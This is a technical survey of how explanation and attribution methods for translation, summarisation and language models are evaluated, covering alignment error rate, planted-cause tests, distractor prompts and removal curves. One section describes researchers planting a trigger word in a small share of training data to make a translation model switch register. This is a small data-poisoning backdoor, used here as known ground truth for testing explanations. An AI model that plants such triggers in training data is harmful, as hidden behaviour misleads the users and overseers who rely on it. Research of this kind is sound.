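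Ding and colleagues also let the models translate freely. Nobody had aligned these translations by hand, so they used an automatic aligner to build the reference, which means this test measures agreement with another program. The transformer's alignment error rate on German–English was 50.2 with attention and 26.6 with the smoothed gradient, and the ranking of methods was similar to the one against human alignments.

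In *On the Word Alignment from Neural Machine Translation*, Xintong Li, Guanlin Li and colleagues (2019) tested prediction difference on six-layer transformers, removing each source word by setting its embedding to zero. The alignment error rate (AER) was 41.8 for Chinese–English and 42.8 for German–English, compared with 45.2 and 54.0 for attention in its best layer. Replacing the word with randomly drawn words takes more computation and is hardly better, with a Chinese–English AER of 41.7 after 50 draws.

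They then aligned the model's own translations of 200 Chinese sentences by hand, which most studies avoid because of the cost. On these translations, prediction difference had an AER of 20.4, better than fast-align's 25.2. On the human translations, fast-align had come out ahead, with an AER of 36.6. The two sets have different target texts, so their error rates are not comparable, but the reversal suggests that forcing can put an explanation method at a disadvantage.

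ALTI+, from Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, follows influence through the network instead. Apart from bias terms, the output $\tilde{x}_i$ of a transformer's attention block at position $i$ is a sum of vectors $T_i(x_j)$, one from each input position $j$. A position gets a larger share the closer its vector is to the sum:

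$$c_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \lVert \tilde{x}_i \rVert_1 - \lVert \tilde{x}_i - T_i(x_j) \rVert_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\ \lVert \tilde{x}_i \rVert_1 - \lVert \tilde{x}_i - T_i(x_k) \rVert_1\big)}$$

The norm here is the sum of absolute values. If the output (4, 2) is the sum of (3, 1) and (1, 1), its norm is 6 and its distances from the two vectors are 2 and 4. Subtracting these distances from the norm gives 4 and 2, so the shares are 0.67 and 0.33.

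ALTI+ multiplies the shares along each path through the layers and adds up the paths, much as CAGE does between tokens. In the decoder, the source information joins a vector that carries the prefix, and ALTI+ divides that vector's share among the prefix tokens. Source and prefix scores are then parts of one total, which shows how much the model relies on each. For example, when Ferrando and colleagues provoked hallucinations by inserting an unknown-word token into the prefix, they could see from the scores that a German–English model largely ignored the source.

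On the 508 hand-aligned German–English pairs, ALTI+'s contribution shares had a mean alignment error rate (AER, lower is better) of 38.8 across six-layer models trained from five random seeds. Raw attention had an AER of 47.7, and an earlier method that uses vector lengths had 41.4. These shares come from one step in the fifth layer, where the decoder reads the encoder's output, so the AER doesn't cover the full map of source and prefix scores, which is the main point of ALTI+.

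There is a further gap between that step and the source words. By Ferrando and colleagues' own measure, only 41% of the content at a position in the encoder's last layer comes from the word at that position, so a strong link to the position of "job" is only partly a link to the word itself. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) raised the same problem for recurrent models, where each word's representation also draws on the entire sentence.

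### How the layer and the extraction rule change the score

Xintong Li and colleagues computed the AER of attention in every layer of their six-layer models:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English | 73.3 | 52.7 | 45.2 | 51.2 | 86.9 | 92.1 |
| German–English | 88.4 | 72.1 | 56.7 | 54.0 | 82.4 | 94.0 |

As a baseline, they linked words by how strongly they occur together in the training data, without using a translation model. This baseline scored 65.7 for Chinese–English and 53.0 for German–English, and no layer of the German–English model beat the baseline for that pair.

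The best layer also differs between studies. Ferrando and colleagues used the fifth of six layers, where raw attention had an AER of 47.7, because earlier research had found that the penultimate layer tends to learn alignments. In Xintong Li and colleagues' models, the fifth layer was among the worst, so an evaluator can't rely on a layer number from another paper. Picking the layer with the lowest AER favours attention, because the choice uses the same human alignments as the scoring and takes the best of six results, while prediction difference has only one.

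The extraction rule can matter just as much, even when the map stays the same. In the Dutch example, one link per target word gave an AER of 0.22. If the evaluator instead accepts every link with a score of at least 0.10, there are 11 links, of which 5 are possible, including 4 that are sure, and the AER rises to 1 − 9/15 = 0.40. With a threshold of 0.20, the wrong link for "De" disappears, 4 links remain, and the AER falls to 1 − 7/8 = 0.125.

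Many studies also combine links from two models, one for each translation direction, such as German–English and English–German. They keep the links on which both models agree and add some neighbouring ones. For Ding and colleagues' convolutional models with smoothed gradients, the French results improved from 21.2 and 18.1 in the single directions to 8.5 combined. This is sensible if the goal is good alignments, but it is an odd way to test an explanation because the combined links describe neither model.

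Another correction is to ignore the final punctuation mark, because attention often concentrates on the full stop or the end marker of the source. *Mask-Align* (2020) reports that this lowers the AER of ordinary attention by 7.7 points. Ferrando and colleagues found that attention to the end marker rises when more of the information comes from the prefix, and concluded that the model uses the marker to skip the source. The correction therefore improves the alignment by removing evidence of how the model behaves.

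*What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (2017) computes the cross-entropy between the attention weights and the human alignment, without first extracting an alignment from the weights. If annotators link a target word to a single source word, the loss is the negative logarithm of that source word's share. In the Dutch map, "teacher" has 0.37 of the source scores for "leraar", which gives a loss of 0.99, and "The" has 0.18 of those for "De", which gives a loss of 1.74. However, a map with widely spread scores gets a high loss even when its top-ranked words are all correct.

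### Large language models

Very little work applies this test to large language models. The experiments above used dedicated translation models, as did Nourbakhsh and colleagues in their 2026 comparison, which replaces the alignment test with another one. In *LaTIM*, Pitorro and Treviso (2025) came closer by using AER to compare explanations of Mamba, a language-model architecture without attention, on German–English and French–English translation. However, they used small models, one with 370 million parameters, and fine-tuned them for the task.

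*AlignAtt4LLM* (Fuxa and Macháček, 2026) does use alignments with a general-purpose model, Gemma-4 E4B, but for a practical purpose. Its system translates speech while the speaker is still talking, so it has to determine whether a drafted word depends on speech that may still change. Fuxa and Macháček used alignments from another language model, GPT-5-mini, to score each attention head by how often its highest weight fell on the aligned source token. They kept the best eight heads for each language pair. This shows that some heads track alignments well enough to be useful, but the paper was not designed to test whether attention explains the translation.

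Their measurements also suggest a difficulty in computing an alignment error rate (AER) for this type of model, where the source shares one prompt with the instructions and the translation so far. On 78 diagnostic examples, about 17% of the attention from the drafted words went to the source and 81% to the rest of the prompt. The AER would be based only on the 17%.

### What agreement with annotators can show

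Some target words correspond to nothing in the source. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation*, Jierui Li, Lemao Liu and colleagues (2020) found that such words made up 7.8%, 4.7% and 9.2% of three test sets. One English reference, for example, contains "as a result of", which matches nothing in the Chinese sentence. An evaluator can skip these words or count every link to them as an error, but neither method shows whether the explanation identified why the model produced them.

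The problem also affects target words that have an aligned source word but depend more on the prefix. Xintong Li and colleagues divided target words according to whether removing a source word or a prefix word had the larger effect. About three in ten depended more on the prefix. For these, prediction difference had an AER of 63.3 on Chinese–English, compared with 33.0 for the others. Part of this gap arises because these words are harder to align with any method. Fast-align also did worse on them (50.8 against 31.0). But a source-only map can't show a cause that is in the prefix. In "Zheng He is a world famous navigator", prediction difference linked "a" to the Chinese word for navigator when it considered only the source. With the prefix included, it linked "a" to "is", which is a better explanation but can't improve the AER, because the AER counts only links to source words.

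A model may also rightly use source words that no annotator would link to the output word. In the earlier "l'homme" example, the choice of "l'" depends on "man", but an annotator may well link "l'" only to "the". Negative influence causes a similar conflict. In one of Ding and colleagues' German sentences, the word "nur" ("only") counted strongly against the English word "should". A method that ignores the sign of an influence gives "nur" a high score for "should". This counts as an error in the AER, even though "nur" did influence the prediction, because people link only words that translate each other.

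Even a perfect AER would establish only plausibility. In the Dutch example, the link from "zijn" to "her" lowers the error rate, although "her" can't explain the masculine form. Xintong Li and colleagues trained a small alignment model on the translation model's internal vectors, with fast-align's output as the target. On human translations it had a lower AER than prediction difference (38.9 against 41.8 for Chinese–English), but they warn against using it to understand the translation model, because it has partly learned to imitate fast-align. Ding and colleagues, who used this test for their own results, suggest that researchers may want to avoid alignment as a benchmark for saliency because alignments are ambiguous.

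Still, agreement with human alignments is a reasonable minimum expectation where translation is nearly word for word. If a model turns "job" into "baan" and no other source word suggests employment, an explanation that gives "job" almost no weight is probably wrong. Results from Jierui Li and colleagues support this limited use of alignment. On three test sets, prediction difference always had the lowest AER (32.7 to 50.6) and the unsmoothed dot product of gradient and embedding always had the highest (73.5 to 79.2). Prediction difference also came first and the dot product last in their alternative test, which trains a second model on the words that an explanation selects. Attention and gradient length came in between, and their order under AER varied by test set.

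A very high alignment error rate (AER) on fairly literal text is a good reason to distrust an explanation method, but a difference of a few points is only a weak reason to prefer one method to another.

### Why summaries have no equivalent reference

A translation has to convey the whole source, so most of its words have a counterpart there, whereas a summary leaves out most of the document and may compress several sentences into one phrase. Suppose a report mentions in its second sentence that a company cut 400 jobs, and in its ninth that 400 employees had to leave. If the summary reads "The firm laid off 400 people", the model could have used either sentence or both. An annotator can mark which sentences support the summary, but can't tell which of them the model used.

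The AER formula doesn't help here. If annotators mark every supporting passage as possible and none as sure, then $|S|$ is zero, and a map with five links to supporting passages has an AER of 1 − (0 + 5)/(5 + 0) = 0. A map that points only to the second sentence and one that points only to the ninth would both get this perfect score. Adding up word scores by sentence, which Sarti and colleagues suggest for summaries, makes such maps easier to read but doesn't provide correct answers to check them against.

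## Testing on cases where the right explanation is known

If nobody can mark the right explanation in existing text, an evaluator can construct cases where it is known in advance. For example, they can train a translation model on data in which a particular English word always comes with informal French, then check that an explanation finds this word. They can also insert irrelevant text, called a distractor, and check that an explanation leaves it out. This approach works for any kind of output, including summaries and chatbot answers, as long as the model behaves as intended.

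### Explaining a system from its answers alone

In *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2017) presented an early method called SOCRAT and tried it on pronunciation, translation and dialogue. SOCRAT needs only the text a system returns, with no probabilities or gradients, so it can also explain a human translator's output.

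It starts by producing many variations of the input with a variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. The encoder turns a sentence into a mean vector $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and the decoder turns vectors back into sentences. SOCRAT draws random vectors around the mean and decodes each of them:

$$\tilde{z} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu,\ \text{diag}(\alpha\sigma)\big)$$

A larger $\alpha$ gives more varied but less sensible sentences. The autoencoder turned "Students said they looked forward to his class" into "Students said they looked forward to his history", but also into "What having they: visit to his language?"

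The system under study then answers every variation. For each token $y_j$ of the original output, SOCRAT fits a logistic regression that predicts whether $y_j$ appears in a new output $\tilde{y}$, given which of the original input tokens are still in the new input $\tilde{x}$:

$$P(y_j \in \tilde{y} \mid \tilde{x}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-\sum_i \theta_{ij}\, \phi_i(\tilde{x})\big)}$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if input token $i$ is present and 0 if it isn't, and the coefficient $\theta_{ij}$ is the attribution score. If "leraar" has a coefficient of 3 for "teacher" and −1 for "job", the formula gives "leraar" a probability of 0.88 when both words are present, 0.95 with only "teacher" and 0.27 with only "job". The regression is Bayesian, so it also estimates how uncertain each coefficient is, which matters when a word is in nearly every variation and there is little evidence about what happens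 without it.

Finally, SOCRAT sorts the input and output tokens into groups so that the total weight of the links between groups is as low as possible. Suppose the link students–Studenten has a weight of 3, class–Kurs 2, students–Kurs 0.5 and class–Studenten 0.2. Grouping "students" with "Studenten" and "class" with "Kurs" cuts links with a total weight of 0.7, while the opposite grouping cuts links with a total weight of 5. To allow for errors in the estimated weights, the method treats a chosen number of the cut links as being as strong as their uncertainty allows. If the weight of class–Studenten were 0.2 ± 2, the total for the first grouping would be 2.7 in the worst case, which is still less than 5. The groups with the weakest links to the rest count as the most relevant.

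### One measured test and several illustrations

Only one of SOCRAT's tests has an error rate over many cases. It uses the CMU pronunciation dictionary, which has about 130,000 entries. The entry for "vowels", for example, lists the sounds V, AW1, AH0, L and Z. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola picked 100 entries at random and marked by hand which letters correspond to which sounds. They treated the dictionary as the system under study and used words at most two letter edits away as the variations. SOCRAT's alignment error rate was about ten points above that of a statistical aligner trained on the entire dictionary. This is a good result, because SOCRAT used only the neighbours of one word at a time, and it forms groups while the error rate counts pairs.

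But the test bypasses the autoencoder, which is probably the hardest part to get right for sentences. A dictionary also stores each pronunciation whole, so the letter "v" in "vowels" doesn't cause the sound V the way an input token can cause an output token. The hand-made links describe regular patterns in English spelling, much as word alignments describe correspondences between languages.

The translation examples have no known correct explanations to check against. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola explained English–German translations made by Microsoft's Azure service, a neural model and a native German speaker, using 100 variations of each sentence. For the sentence about the students, the groups were mostly the same for all three translators, although the translations differed. The coefficients were higher for the human, perhaps because seeing all the variations together led to more consistent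 translations.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also trained a deliberately mediocre dialogue system on about 14 million two-line film exchanges. It answered "What do you mean it doesn't matter?" with "I don't know", as if it had understood the question. Using 50 variations of the question, SOCRAT detected little influence from any words except "What" and "you". They concluded that the system had probably memorised a link between question words and stock replies.

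To support this conclusion, they pointed to the dialogue system's attention weights, which had a similar pattern. They also compared SOCRAT's groups with attention for the neural translator and found that the two largely agreed. This is weak support, since attention is itself an explanation method with a mixed record, and two methods that agree could both be wrong. Asking the dialogue system other questions that begin with "What" would have been a more direct check.

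### Planting a false association

In another experiment, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola planted the cause in the training data. They took about 6,000 English–French sentence pairs with informal French, for example with the pronoun "tu", and added "However" to the beginning of the English sentences. They then trained a translation model on a mixture of these pairs and 1 million pairs that had no "however" on the English side, so the altered pairs made up only about 0.6% of the data.

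The translator rendered "However, you might think this is good" in informal French, with two uses of "tu". SOCRAT linked "However" strongly to "tu" and "peux" ("can"), but found no such link between "you" and the second "tu". The attention weights also connected "However" to the informal words. When the researchers removed "However", the translation became formal. This is better evidence than the attention weights because it shows the word's effect on the output.

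However, this example is a single sentence, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola don't report how often the trigger word worked or how often SOCRAT found it. A model may fail to learn a planted rule, or learn it only for some sentences, and then the supposedly right explanation is wrong. Suppose a translation model uses "tu" in 70 of 100 sentences that begin with "However", and 40 of those 70 translations still contain "tu" after "However" is removed. The evaluator has confirmed the planted cause in only 30 sentences. An explanation that points to "However" in all 70 would match the planted rule every time but might be wrong in 40 cases.

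Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also looked for gender bias in the Azure translator, without planting any themselves. Given English sentences with no stated gender, the translator used masculine forms for a talented doctor and feminine forms for a charming dancer. SOCRAT found strong links from "doctor" to the masculine "ce" and from "charming" to "danseuse", the French word for a female dancer. Links between distant parts of the sentence were much weaker in a plural example that didn't require a choice of gender. These findings are plausible, but there is no independently known explanation to check them against.

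### Finding the smallest sufficient context

Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, approached explanation differently. They looked for a rationale, meaning a subset of the context that explains a prediction. Their ideal rationale is the smallest set of tokens $S$ that would make the model predict the same next token:

$$\min_{S} |S| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_{y'} p(y' \mid y_S) = y_t$$

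For example, in one sentence the Supreme Court rejects "a challenge to the constitutionality of the death penalty". GPT-2 needed only "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the" to predict "constitutionality".

Checking every subset is impractical for all but short texts, since 35 words have about 34 billion subsets. Vafa and colleagues use a greedy search instead. It starts with the word just before the prediction, then repeatedly adds whichever token most increases the probability of the word to be explained, until that word is the model's top prediction. In their example, the word to explain is "bark" and the rationale so far is "dogs". Adding "loud" gives "bark" a probability of 0.41, while "hungry" gives 0.13, "The" 0.04 and "and" 0.03, so the search picks "loud". With GPT-2 Large, the greedy search took 0.30 seconds per example on average, compared with more than a minute for an exhaustive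 search.

The search works only if the model can predict sensibly from incomplete text, which ordinary training doesn't teach it to do. If GPT-2 is given only the word "the", and that word isn't in the first position, its top prediction for the next word is another "the". Vafa and colleagues therefore trained the model further on texts with missing words. Half the time the model received the complete context. The other half, they chose at random how many words to keep, and then which ones. For GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, this took 15 hours on a single graphics processor.

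An artificial language with known probabilities shows the benefit of training a model with missing words. Each string has 17 random binary digits, an equals sign, and then whichever digit was more common. A model that has seen only one digit, say a 1, should give a probability of about 0.60 that the final digit is 1, because the other 16 digits are still unknown. A model with ordinary training did not account for this uncertainty. A model trained with missing words came close to the correct probabilities, and the two models did equally well on complete strings.

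The extra training didn't reduce GPT-2's accuracy on ordinary text or the quality of a German–English translation model. But the original and retrained models could perform equally well while relying on different words. Strictly speaking, the rationales explain the retrained model, so anyone using them to explain a model already in use would have to show that they also hold for the original.

### Adding text that should not matter

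To test their rationales, Vafa and colleagues wrote prompts in which an early word determines the last one, with an irrelevant sentence in between. In one prompt, a traveller lands in Japan, a sentence in brackets mentions a frightening dream about the traveller's grandmother, and the text ends with "I was staying in the capital". The expected next word is "Tokyo", so a good rationale should include "Japan" and nothing from the sentence in brackets. Other prompts used pairs such as "uncles" and "aunts" or "tall" and "taller". The researchers kept 175 examples that GPT-2 completed correctly, and used only cases where the prediction was the same with and without the irrelevant sentence.

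For comparison, they turned other attribution methods into rationales by adding tokens in order of their scores until the model made the right prediction. One of these methods, attention rollout, multiplies attention weights through the layers to follow indirect influence. The table shows the average number of tokens in each rationale and the share of rationales with no token from the distractor:

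| Method | Tokens, retrained GPT-2 | No distractor, retrained | Tokens, original GPT-2 | No distractor, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 22.5 | 6% | 24.8 | 8% |
| Input × gradient | 38.0 | 1% | 41.1 | 0% |
| Integrated gradients | 28.1 | 0% | 34.9 | 0% |
| Attention rollout | 36.9 | 12% | 38.4 | 5% |
| Attention, last layer | 16.7 | 13% | 20.1 | 3% |
| Attention, all layers | 14.5 | 2% | 19.5 | 2% |
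| Greedy search | 7.1 | 43% | 13.1 | 30% |

Greedy search clearly did best, but more than half of its rationales still included a distractor token. Every method included the decisive word, such as "Japan", in at least 99% of cases, but this is easy for a rationale of 38 tokens. On 40 examples with short solutions, the greedy rationales averaged 1.2 times the length of the shortest possible ones, while the other methods' rationales averaged 2.6 to 7.4 times that length.

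Short rationales have an advantage here because they have fewer chances to include a distractor token, but this can't explain the whole difference. In the Japan prompt, 15 of the 35 words are in the distractor, so seven words drawn at random would avoid it only about 1% of the time.

The stopping rule is a bigger concern. If a method correctly ranks "Japan" and "capital" first but ranks some small word that GPT-2 also needs twentieth, its rationale will include all the words ranked in between, many of them from the distractor. The greedy search avoids this because it chooses each word for its effect on the same prediction that determines when to stop.

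A comparison with human rationales suggests that this matters. Vafa and colleagues used 107 story passages from Lambada, a dataset in which people need a wide context to guess the final word. One volunteer ranked the words of a passage by how informative they were, and another saw them one at a time until they could guess the final word. People needed 6.0 words on average. The greedy rationales averaged 17.9 tokens and had an F1 score of 0.35 against the human rationales, where 1 means identical sets and 0 means no overlap. Rationales based on attention averaged over all layers had 48.7 tokens and an F1 of 0.28. After only five tokens, though, attention agreed better with the human choices than greedy search did.

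Alignments from 500 German–English sentence pairs gave a similar result. With full rationales, greedy search had the lowest alignment error rate, 78 compared with 82 for attention averaged over all layers. But the first source word it chose was correct 64% of the time, compared with 66% for averaged attention.

### Joining unrelated translations

For their other distractor test, Vafa and colleagues joined unrelated sentences. They translated German sentences separately, then combined 500 random pairs, with the two German sentences first and the two English translations after them. A word in the second translation should depend only on the second German sentence and on earlier words of its own translation. A rationale "crosses over" when it includes a token from the wrong sentence. Crossovers on the source side involve German tokens, and those on the target side involve English ones:

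| Method | Mean crossovers, source | Mean crossovers, target | Rationales that cross, source | Rationales that cross, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.40 | 0.44 | 6% | 6% |
| Input × gradient | 6.25 | 5.57 | 42% | 41% |
| Integrated gradients | 2.08 | 1.68 | 23% | 14% |
| Attention, last layer | 0.63 | 2.41 | 9% | 24% |
| Attention, all layers | 0.58 | 0.80 | 8% | 12% |
| Greedy search | 0.12 | 0.12 | 9% | 2% |

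Greedy search had the fewest crossovers on average, but gradient-length rationales were less likely to cross over on the source side. When a gradient-length rationale did cross over, it included about seven wrong German tokens, compared with one or two for greedy search. Which method does better therefore depends on whether the evaluator counts wrong tokens or the rationales that contain them.

The test assumes that the model ignores the neighbouring sentence, because it originally translated each sentence separately. But the rationales are for the joined text, and the model may have used the neighbour when reading that. A faithful explanation would then include words from the neighbour and lose points. The translation test had no filter for this problem, unlike the Japan prompts, where the model had to make the same prediction with and without the distractor.

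Earlier output tokens are especially tricky to judge because they may be genuine reasons for the next word. The full stop at the end of the first translation, for example, can help the model predict the start of a new sentence. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that an evaluator has to specify which tokens may receive credit before judging an explanation. In the translation "Le chien est noir" ("The dog is black"), the words "Le chien est" help predict "noir", but they aren't the English word it came from. When Nguyen applied integrated gradients to 120 questions answered by the language model OLMoE, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the attribution and the question received 25%. An answer key that allows only prompt tokens would count that 29% as a mistake, although much of it may be correct.

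### Checking whether the planted cause has an effect

Later tests use larger models and longer inputs, but they don't always confirm that the model used the planted evidence. *DeltaTrace* (2026) includes tasks where a language model must find a few planted facts in a long text. It measures how much of the known evidence is in the top-scoring 10% of input tokens. This measure makes sense if the model took its answer from that evidence, but a correct answer alone doesn't prove that it did.

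*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* uses a test that is more vulnerable to this problem. Each of the test's 2,000 paragraphs joins part of a story to a science passage and is followed by a question about the science. One question is in which part of a plant photosynthesis mainly takes place. A large model probably knows that the answer is "leaves" without reading the passage, so it isn't clear that its answer comes from the passage.

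The scores are also hard to interpret. The formula takes the share of attribution on the relevant science words and subtracts the share on the story. HETA's attribution scores are never negative and add up to one after rescaling, so its result can't exceed 1. But the published values for HETA are between 4.25 and 5.10, so the stated formula can't have produced them.

Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, provide the most convincing recent test because they measure the effect of the planted information. They wrote prompts containing records such as "river: M" among other records and unrelated prose, and asked the model for the letter paired with a given word. In a harder version, the model has to follow one record to a second one. In another, a word appears with two different letters and the model has to return the first. They used a task with a given model only if the model solved at least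 80% of 20 trial prompts, which excluded some tasks for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

They then replaced individual tokens with others of the same kind, such as one letter with another, and measured the change in the difference between the logit of the correct answer and that of a letter not used in any record. They did this twice for each token and averaged the sizes of the two changes. If replacing the "M" lowers the difference by 9 the first time and by 7 the second, its measured effect is 8. If the two replacements of a filler word change the difference by +0.2 and −0.1, its effect is 0.15. An explanation gets a high score if it ranks 12 selected tokens of the prompt in nearly the same order as these measured effects.

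The method they tested, also called RIFT, treats attention like an electrical network. Each connection between two layers has a conductance $c$, based on the attention weight and on the part of a token's vector that the layer passes on unchanged. The score of a token depends on its best single path to the answer:

$$s_i = \left(\min_{\text{paths from } i}\ \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{1}{c_\ell}\right)^{-1}$$

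A path with two connections of 0.5 has a resistance of 2 + 2 = 4, and so a score of 0.25. A path with connections of 0.99 and 0.01 has a resistance of about 101 and a score of about 0.01, so one weak connection is enough to bring a path's score close to zero.

Jin and colleagues developed RIFT on one set of prompts and fixed their criteria before testing it on 576 others, using four models from the Qwen and Llama families. The average rank correlation between RIFT's scores and the measured effects was between 0.52 and 0.68, depending on the model and the kind of prompt. That is fairly close to the agreement between two random replacements of the same tokens, whose measured effects had correlations of only 0.59 to 0.71 with each other. In every planned comparison, RIFT beat attention rollout, the related attention flow method, and a baseline that favours tokens near the answer.

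The experiments also revealed a weakness that could affect many planted tests. In 383 of 384 prompts for the Qwen models, attention flow ranked the tokens exactly from first to last, regardless of their content. Methods like this add up all the paths through the network, and early tokens have far more of them. In a 28-layer model, there are 28 paths to the answer from the previous token and about $3 \times 10^{27}$ from a token 100 places back. If an evaluator always plants the important fact near the beginning, a method with this bias will find it every time. "Japan" comes before the distractor in the earlier prompt, so a method that favours early tokens would have an advantage there too. Evaluators can easily expose such a method by varying the position of the planted fact.

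Even a well-designed planted test is more useful for rejecting methods than for approving them. If replacing a word reliably changes the answer and an explanation gives that word no credit, the explanation is wrong about that case. Passing the test is less informative, because a single trigger word is about the easiest cause to find. In ordinary text, a model can rely on several words together, or on a word it could have made the same prediction without.

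Jin and colleagues partly address this by repeating their test on questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, using 64 questions that each of two models had answered correctly. RIFT again beat all three baselines. But the answers were still single words copied from the text, and Jin and colleagues were testing their own method. They also left gradient and removal methods, which need more computation, out of their planned comparisons. The results therefore don't show that RIFT would work for a summary or a long chain of reasoning, where a planted fact can affect the answer through sentences the model has already written.

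## Removing or keeping the top-ranked words

An evaluator can test an explanation on ordinary text, without planting a cause in it, by removing the words that the explanation ranks highest and measuring how much worse the output gets. The evaluator can also keep only those words and measure how much of the output the model still produces. Neither test needs annotators, and researchers have used both in translation, summarisation, dialogue and question answering.

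### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and removal curves

Comprehensiveness is the fall in an output token's probability when the evaluator removes the $k$ highest-scored words from the source. Sufficiency is the fall when the evaluator keeps only those words. If $R_k$ is the set of the top $k$ words,

$$\text{comp}_k = p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) - p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x_{\setminus R_k})$$

$$\text{suff}_k = p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) - p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x_{R_k})$$

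Suppose a token has a probability of 0.60 with the full source, 0.15 without the top three words and 0.50 with only those three. The comprehensiveness is 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45 and the sufficiency is 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Some papers use other versions of these measures. For example, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counts how often the model's prediction changes.

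Both numbers depend on $k$, so evaluators often remove words one after another and plot the token's probability as a curve. With $p_k$ for the probability after $k$ removals, the area under the curve up to $K$ removals is

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{p_{k-1}+p_k}{2}$$

If one method's ranking gives probabilities of 0.60, 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15, its area is 0.41. If another method's ranking gives 0.60, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15, its area is 0.28. Both have a comprehensiveness of 0.45 after three words, but the second ranking is better because it starts with the word that matters most. A larger area is better when the curve starts from an empty source and adds the top words back.

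A method that selects phrases removes more text than one that selects single words, and usually does more damage for that reason alone. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* therefore perturbs the same number of tokens for every method, and adds a random baseline that perturbs the same number on average.

### Translation: measuring the loss in BLEU

The probability of one token is too narrow a measure for a whole translation, so He, Tu and colleagues (2019) used BLEU in *Towards Understanding Neural Machine Translation with Word Importance*. BLEU scores how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference. They calculated integrated gradients for every pair of source and output words, added up the scores for each source word, and perturbed the one to five words with the highest totals. The model then translated the altered sentence from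 scratch, so it could not use the beginning of the original translation to guess the missing content.

The words were altered in three ways. Deleting "teacher" from "The teacher loses her job" leaves "The loses her job". Masking sets the word's embedding to zero but keeps its place in the sentence. Grammatical replacement swaps the word for another of the same part of speech, which might give "The window loses her job".

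In Chinese–English translation with a transformer, deleting words did the most damage, followed by masking them and then replacing them with grammatical alternatives. Under all three operations, altering the words ranked highest by integrated gradients did more damage than altering those chosen by any other method. Altering five of these words left the BLEU score more than 4 points lower than altering five random words, and about 1 point lower than altering the five that attention ranked highest. Altering random nouns, verbs and adjectives did only slightly more damage than altering random words of any kind, and masking frequent words did less damage than masking random ones.

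The size of the fall alone is weak evidence of how faithful an explanation is. Masking five words lowered the transformer's BLEU score by 55% and an older recurrent model's by 64%, which would take a score of 24 down to about 11 and 9 respectively. He and colleagues conclude that the recurrent model is less robust, but the larger fall doesn't show that its explanations are more faithful. The order of the methods is more informative. Integrated gradients also beat attention and random word selection for the recurrent model, and for the transformer in both directions between English and each of Chinese, French and Japanese.

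He and colleagues also tested erasure, which masks one source word at a time and uses the loss in BLEU as the word's score. Erasure did best when the test masked a single word, as expected, because the score and the test are then the same measurement. When the test masked two or more words, integrated gradients did better. The effects of single removals don't necessarily add up. If either "river" or "water" is enough for a model to choose the right meaning of "bank", removing one does no harm, but removing both does.

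BLEU biases the test towards source words that correspond to several words of the translation, because they affect more of the score. In the Chinese–English data, words with two or more English counterparts made up 8.7% of the source but received 14.6% of the importance from integrated gradients. He et al. expected this, since such words contribute more to the translation's length and its BLEU score. But a word can determine a pronoun's gender and change almost nothing else in the translation, so it would hardly affect the score.

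BLEU also measures whether removing a word makes the translation worse, but the test should measure whether the translation changes at all. If removing an influential word made the Dutch translation switch from the wrong "zijn" to the correct "haar", the BLEU score would rise and the test would treat the word as unimportant.

He and colleagues also ran a test on unaltered sentences. Ten annotators checked a transformer's translations of 500 Chinese sentences and marked 553 words, in 178 of the sentences, that it had failed to translate properly. A word that is missing from the translation should have had little influence on it, so the researchers checked whether the lowest-scored words were the ones that annotators had marked. Using the lowest 15%, integrated gradients had an F1 score of 0.34, compared with 0.19 for erasure and 0.12 for attention. Integrated gradients is too inaccurate to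 find translation errors reliably, but it did best in this test, as it did in the removal test.

### Summaries: separating the words that need the document

Removing source words can't reveal much about an output token that never depended on the source. After "Barack", a summariser can write "Obama" without using the article, so even a perfect explanation would have a comprehensiveness near zero. *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution* (Xu and Durrett, 2021) therefore sorted output tokens by their dependence on the source before testing any explanations.

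They used BART, a transformer available both as a general language model and as a summariser. For each token of a generated summary, they compared the full summariser's probabilities with those of two models that saw only the prefix: the general language model, and the summariser without its article. Their distance between two sets of probabilities is

$$D(P,Q) = \sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

which is 0 if the sets are identical and 2 if they have no words in common. In one summary, the token after "David" was "Cameron". The summariser gave it a probability of 0.99 with the article and 0.01 without it, so the distance was close to 2. "Khan" after "Sadiq" had a probability of 0.99 either way.

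The combination of the two distances gives each token's generation mode. These are the proportions for XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries:

| Generation mode | Which models agree with the full summariser without the article | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Context | neither | 69.6% |
| Language model | both | 17.6% |
| Pretraining | only the general language model | 2.5% |
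| Fine-tuning | only the summariser | 2.1% |

The remaining tokens, about 8%, fall between the categories. Tokens in the fine-tuning mode often come from stock phrases in the training summaries, such as "letters from African journalists". The pretraining mode can reveal memorised articles. On another news dataset, the general language model completed "Kylie" with "Jenner" with a suspiciously high probability of 0.99. Xu and Durrett then found 512 of that dataset's 11,490 test examples in a public web collection of the kind used for pretraining.

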